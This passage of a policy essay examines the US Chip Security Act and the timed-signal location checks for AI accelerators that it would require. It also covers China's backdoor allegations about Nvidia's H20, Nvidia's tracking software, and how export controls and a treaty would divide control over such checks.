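By July 2026, lawmakers were moving to add the Act and two other chip export measures to the defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the plan for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's prospects look good, but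 it was not yet law on 5 December 2026.

### What a timed signal can establish

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a data-centre chip. The signals often cannot get through the building's walls, and an owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative uses "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip an unpredictable number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The signature identifies the chip, and the round-trip delay limits how far it can be from the landmark.

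No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time t, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

d ≤ ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The division by two allows for the journey out and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. If the landmark is in Singapore, that rules out the Chinese mainland and the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A reply after 20 milliseconds allows for 3,000 km, a circle that includes Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

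The slower reply does not show that the chip is in China. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and busy equipment adds delay. Even without tampering, a chip therefore always looks farther away than it is, and landmarks have to be fairly close for the check to be useful. An owner can add delay but cannot remove it, so a fast reply is much better evidence than a slow one. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the method does not reveal a chip's exact position, which should make it more acceptable to owners.

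A fast reply shows only that something holding the key is nearby. A smuggler could not pass the check by forwarding the challenge from Malaysia to a chip in China, because the extra distance would delay the reply. But if the smuggler extracted the key, a cheap device in Malaysia could answer while the chip worked elsewhere. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, stressed that owners may have strong motives to give false locations. The check therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key from someone who can examine the chip in a laboratory.

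Some chips will not reply, because they are broken, switched off or disconnected. Suppose regulators check a million chips, of which smugglers have taken 1,000, and all the smuggled chips fail. If 1 per cent of the rest also fail for ordinary reasons, there will be about 11,000 failures, and only about one in eleven will involve a smuggled chip. Repeating the check would rule out temporary faults, but someone would have to visit many of the remaining sites.

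CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a similar conclusion. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared tracking methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They judged that timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads, were more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in. They expect this system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but not trivial cost. They also warn that it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

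Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a server in Singapore, whose user might be an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. One of the companion measures in the defence bill addresses such remote access. A location check would fall further short for an AI agreement, because the parties would also want to know what the chip was computing.

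### The H20 summons

The H20 is an AI accelerator that Nvidia designed to sell in China within US export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip and submit supporting documents.

The regulator's notice referred to American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It included no test results, suspicious code or circuit images, and no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20 appears to have become public since.

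The notice did establish that Americans were openly discussing such features. The Chip Security Act had been introduced less than three months earlier, and the IAPS study had suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places. A proposal to put such a feature in future chips is weak evidence that a chip already on sale has one, but a buyer that expects the seller's government to impose a feature has some reason to ask whether it has already done so.

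In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). These devices were separate from the chips and added to selected shipments, so they do not support the claim about the H20's silicon, but they do show that the US government was willing to hide a monitoring function in this supply chain.

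Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely, but it could not easily have proved that they have none. The H20 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, whose main chip has about 80 billion transistors and a secret layout. China has enough H20s to take many apart, but its laboratories would have no layout to check them against.

Comparing H20s with one another would not help either, because Nvidia could have altered every unit, as the makers of Hezbollah's pagers did. Comparing them with Hopper chips that Nvidia sold elsewhere would be more informative, but the H20 is a restricted version of those chips, so the inspectors would have to distinguish legitimate restrictions from malicious changes. That comparison would also not reveal a function present in the whole Hopper generation.

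In August 2025, without proof of a backdoor, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. The Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, and Reuters reported in November that state-funded data centres could no longer use foreign AI chips. China also wants to build up its own chip makers, so these measures do not show how seriously officials took the alleged backdoor. Beijing denounced the three American measures as a threat to global supply chains when they moved towards inclusion in the defence bill in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

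### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia had to answer to both the US and Chinese governments. On 5 August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He argued that criminals and hostile states would eventually find any secret way into a chip, whoever it was meant for. The main precedent was the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in 1993 that gave officials access to the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, buyers did not trust it, and the government abandoned it. Reber accepted features such as software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

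The backdoor argument is strong against a remote off-switch. If one key could disable every accelerator of a given type, whoever stole it could shut down data centres around the world. The argument is weaker against a location check, which only sends back a signed number and does not control the chip. A faulty check could still expose a chip to attack, but the damage would depend on how the designers connected it to the rest of the chip.

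Supporters of the Act say it rules out the features that Nvidia fears. *The Chip Security Act*, by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, describes kill switches and backdoors as explicitly forbidden. The June text provides only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a set area), or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. It does not forbid manufacturers from including such features, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact, so it gives foreign buyers no guarantee that their chips will be free of them.

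The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The June amendment partly addresses this objection by limiting the department to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and a sponsor of the House bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review, in a report of 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the measures. In Foster's words, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

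This is the recollection of one participant who wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's own products make it believable. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs and can indicate which country they are in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server data and signal delays, which is close to what the Act describes.

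On 30 November 2026, 18 days after Foster's account appeared, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs would have to use the software. The software supplies records for Commerce Department audits and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. That is about 0.5 per cent of the estimated world total of frontier AI chips.

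Foster and the industry association may both be partly right, depending on whether "feasible" means that location checks work with cooperative customers or that they also resist smugglers. Nvidia can evidently collect location data from cooperative customers, but nobody has shown publicly that the system would withstand a smuggler with physical access to the chip in a laboratory. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether its software could prevent smuggling.

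The new requirement also weakens Reber's distinction between controls that owners choose and controls that others impose, because the affected companies must now accept Fleet Intelligence to keep buying from Nvidia. Fleet Intelligence is still software rather than a circuit, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it planned to publish the code that runs on customers' machines.

### A function the buyer cannot inspect

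A location check under the Chip Security Act would not be a hardware trojan, because a trojan is concealed and the check would be set out in public law. A buyer could read the rules, decide whether to accept them, and record every message the chip sent to a landmark. An off-switch hidden in the same chip would be a trojan, and publishing the rules for the location check would not show that the chip has no such switch.

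The check could make a hidden function easier to use. The landmark must send an unpredictable number, or the owner could prepare the answer in advance, so the chip has to accept arbitrary values from outside. A trojan could be designed to activate when it receives one particular value. VNIITF's engineers tried to isolate their processor from this kind of signal, but a location check requires it.

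Replies to location checks can also carry secrets, because many digital signature schemes include a random element that could hide data. A typical signature is 64 bytes, so one reply a day adds up to about 23 kilobytes a year, far too little to export an AI model. But a 32-byte encryption key might leak in one or two replies.

Designers could reduce both dangers. As in the Secure Gateway Device, both sides could contribute to the random number, so that neither chose the value that reached the chip. If the signature scheme allowed only one valid reply to each challenge, as some do, the host could use the chip's public key to confirm that the reply contained nothing extra, although the timing of replies could still carry a little information. Designers could also have a separate device, such as the network card, answer the challenges, since the parties could inspect it more easily than the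 accelerator.

These precautions would not settle the original Chinese complaint, because the accelerator's ordinary data could still trigger a trojan. They would show only that the location check was not the route for an attack, and the Chinese regulator asked Nvidia for a broader assurance.

A buyer in this position has to decide on the basis of motive, knowing which country's laws the designer must obey and what that country's lawmakers are proposing. Foster intends to introduce a bill that would require a licence to run an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Whoever issued the licences could presumably stop a chip from working by refusing one. Many Americans would see this as an ordinary safeguard against smuggling, but a Chinese data-centre owner would reasonably see it as a way for Washington to switch off the owner's chips.

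### Export control and agreement

The same timed signal could serve an export control or a treaty, but the two would divide control over it very differently. Under the Chip Security Act, Congress sets the requirement, an American company implements it, and the Commerce Department decides whether it is good enough. CSET recommends that a third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest, but the department would certify that third party. This might satisfy an American who distrusts Nvidia, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer who distrusts the US government.

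The buyer's only real choice is whether to buy, which gives the United States leverage while its chips are clearly better, but less as alternatives improve. The June amendment addresses this risk by letting the department waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Buyers that switch to Chinese chips also leave the American system altogether, so a check that buyers distrust may cover fewer chips.

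Under an agreement, both sides would approve the specification, and either could refuse a design it could not inspect. Each could run its own landmarks, choose chips at random for destructive testing, and examine the firmware before use. The obligations would also apply to both sides, whereas the Act exempts every chip inside the United States. FlexHEG assumes joint design of this kind. However, Nvidia or a Chinese competitor would have to show at least part of its design to a foreign government, which no export control requires.

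Under an agreement, a state that has accepted limits in return for limits on its rival would also have some interest in a location check that works, provided it can verify its rival's chips too. Smugglers have no such interest, because they gain from defeating export controls and lose nothing if the system collapses. The state might still cheat, but it would have a reason to help repair a weak check instead of exploiting it.

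Negotiators could still learn from export controls how often honest chips fail a timed check, how many landmarks a region needs, and whether anyone manages to extract the keys. The June amendment allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants this to be compulsory because the record could later help verify a treaty. But China would have to take the American figures on trust, and the record would leave out the accelerators in American data centres, which a Chinese monitor would most want to count.
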